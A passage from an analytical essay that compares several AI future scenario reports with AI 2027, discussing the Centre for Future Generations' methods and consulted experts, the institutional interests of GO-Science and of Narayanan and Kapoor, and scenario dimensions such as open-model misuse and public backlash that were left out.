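Not all the alternatives are independent of AI 2027. The Centre for Future Generations names Kokotajlo and Lifland among the experts it consulted, took inspiration from *What 2026 looks like*, and used AI 2027's estimates of computing power as an upper limit. Similarities between its *Take-off* scenario and AI 2027 are therefore not independent confirmation. The Centre also consulted Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the race with China began as a fiction, and it excluded people from the AI industry from the group. None of the affiliations it lists is a union or an institution in the Global South.

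Each alternative also suits the people who produced it. The Centre writes for European policymakers, and Europe is much more important in its futures than in AI 2027. GO-Science worked with the British department for science and technology and left British policy out so that officials could test their own plans against the scenarios. That is sensible, but it means that neither Parliament nor any public campaign in Britain changes what happens in them. GO-Science also expects AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth, which is hard to reconcile with Slow Burn, where AI barely helps the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor are known as critics of exaggerated claims about AI and are turning their essay into a book for 2027, so they have something to lose if AI turns out not to be a normal technology.

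The Centre built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. It considered a scenario in which nobody misuses powerful open models on a large scale, but dropped it because misuse is more relevant to policy, "not because it is unlikely". A reader of the finished set could easily conclude that powerful open models are always misused on a large scale.

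Job losses and a public backlash were also on the Centre's longer list of 25 questions. It left job losses out of the nine because it saw them as a result of more basic changes, and it left out the backlash because it saw it as acting through other events, such as a treaty. It defined a backlash as more than 70 percent of Americans, Europeans and Chinese wanting to shut down AI progress completely, which is a high bar. Yet the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* warns that many people underestimate how strongly societies may resist AI. A sixth scenario could start with that resistance and trace its consequences.
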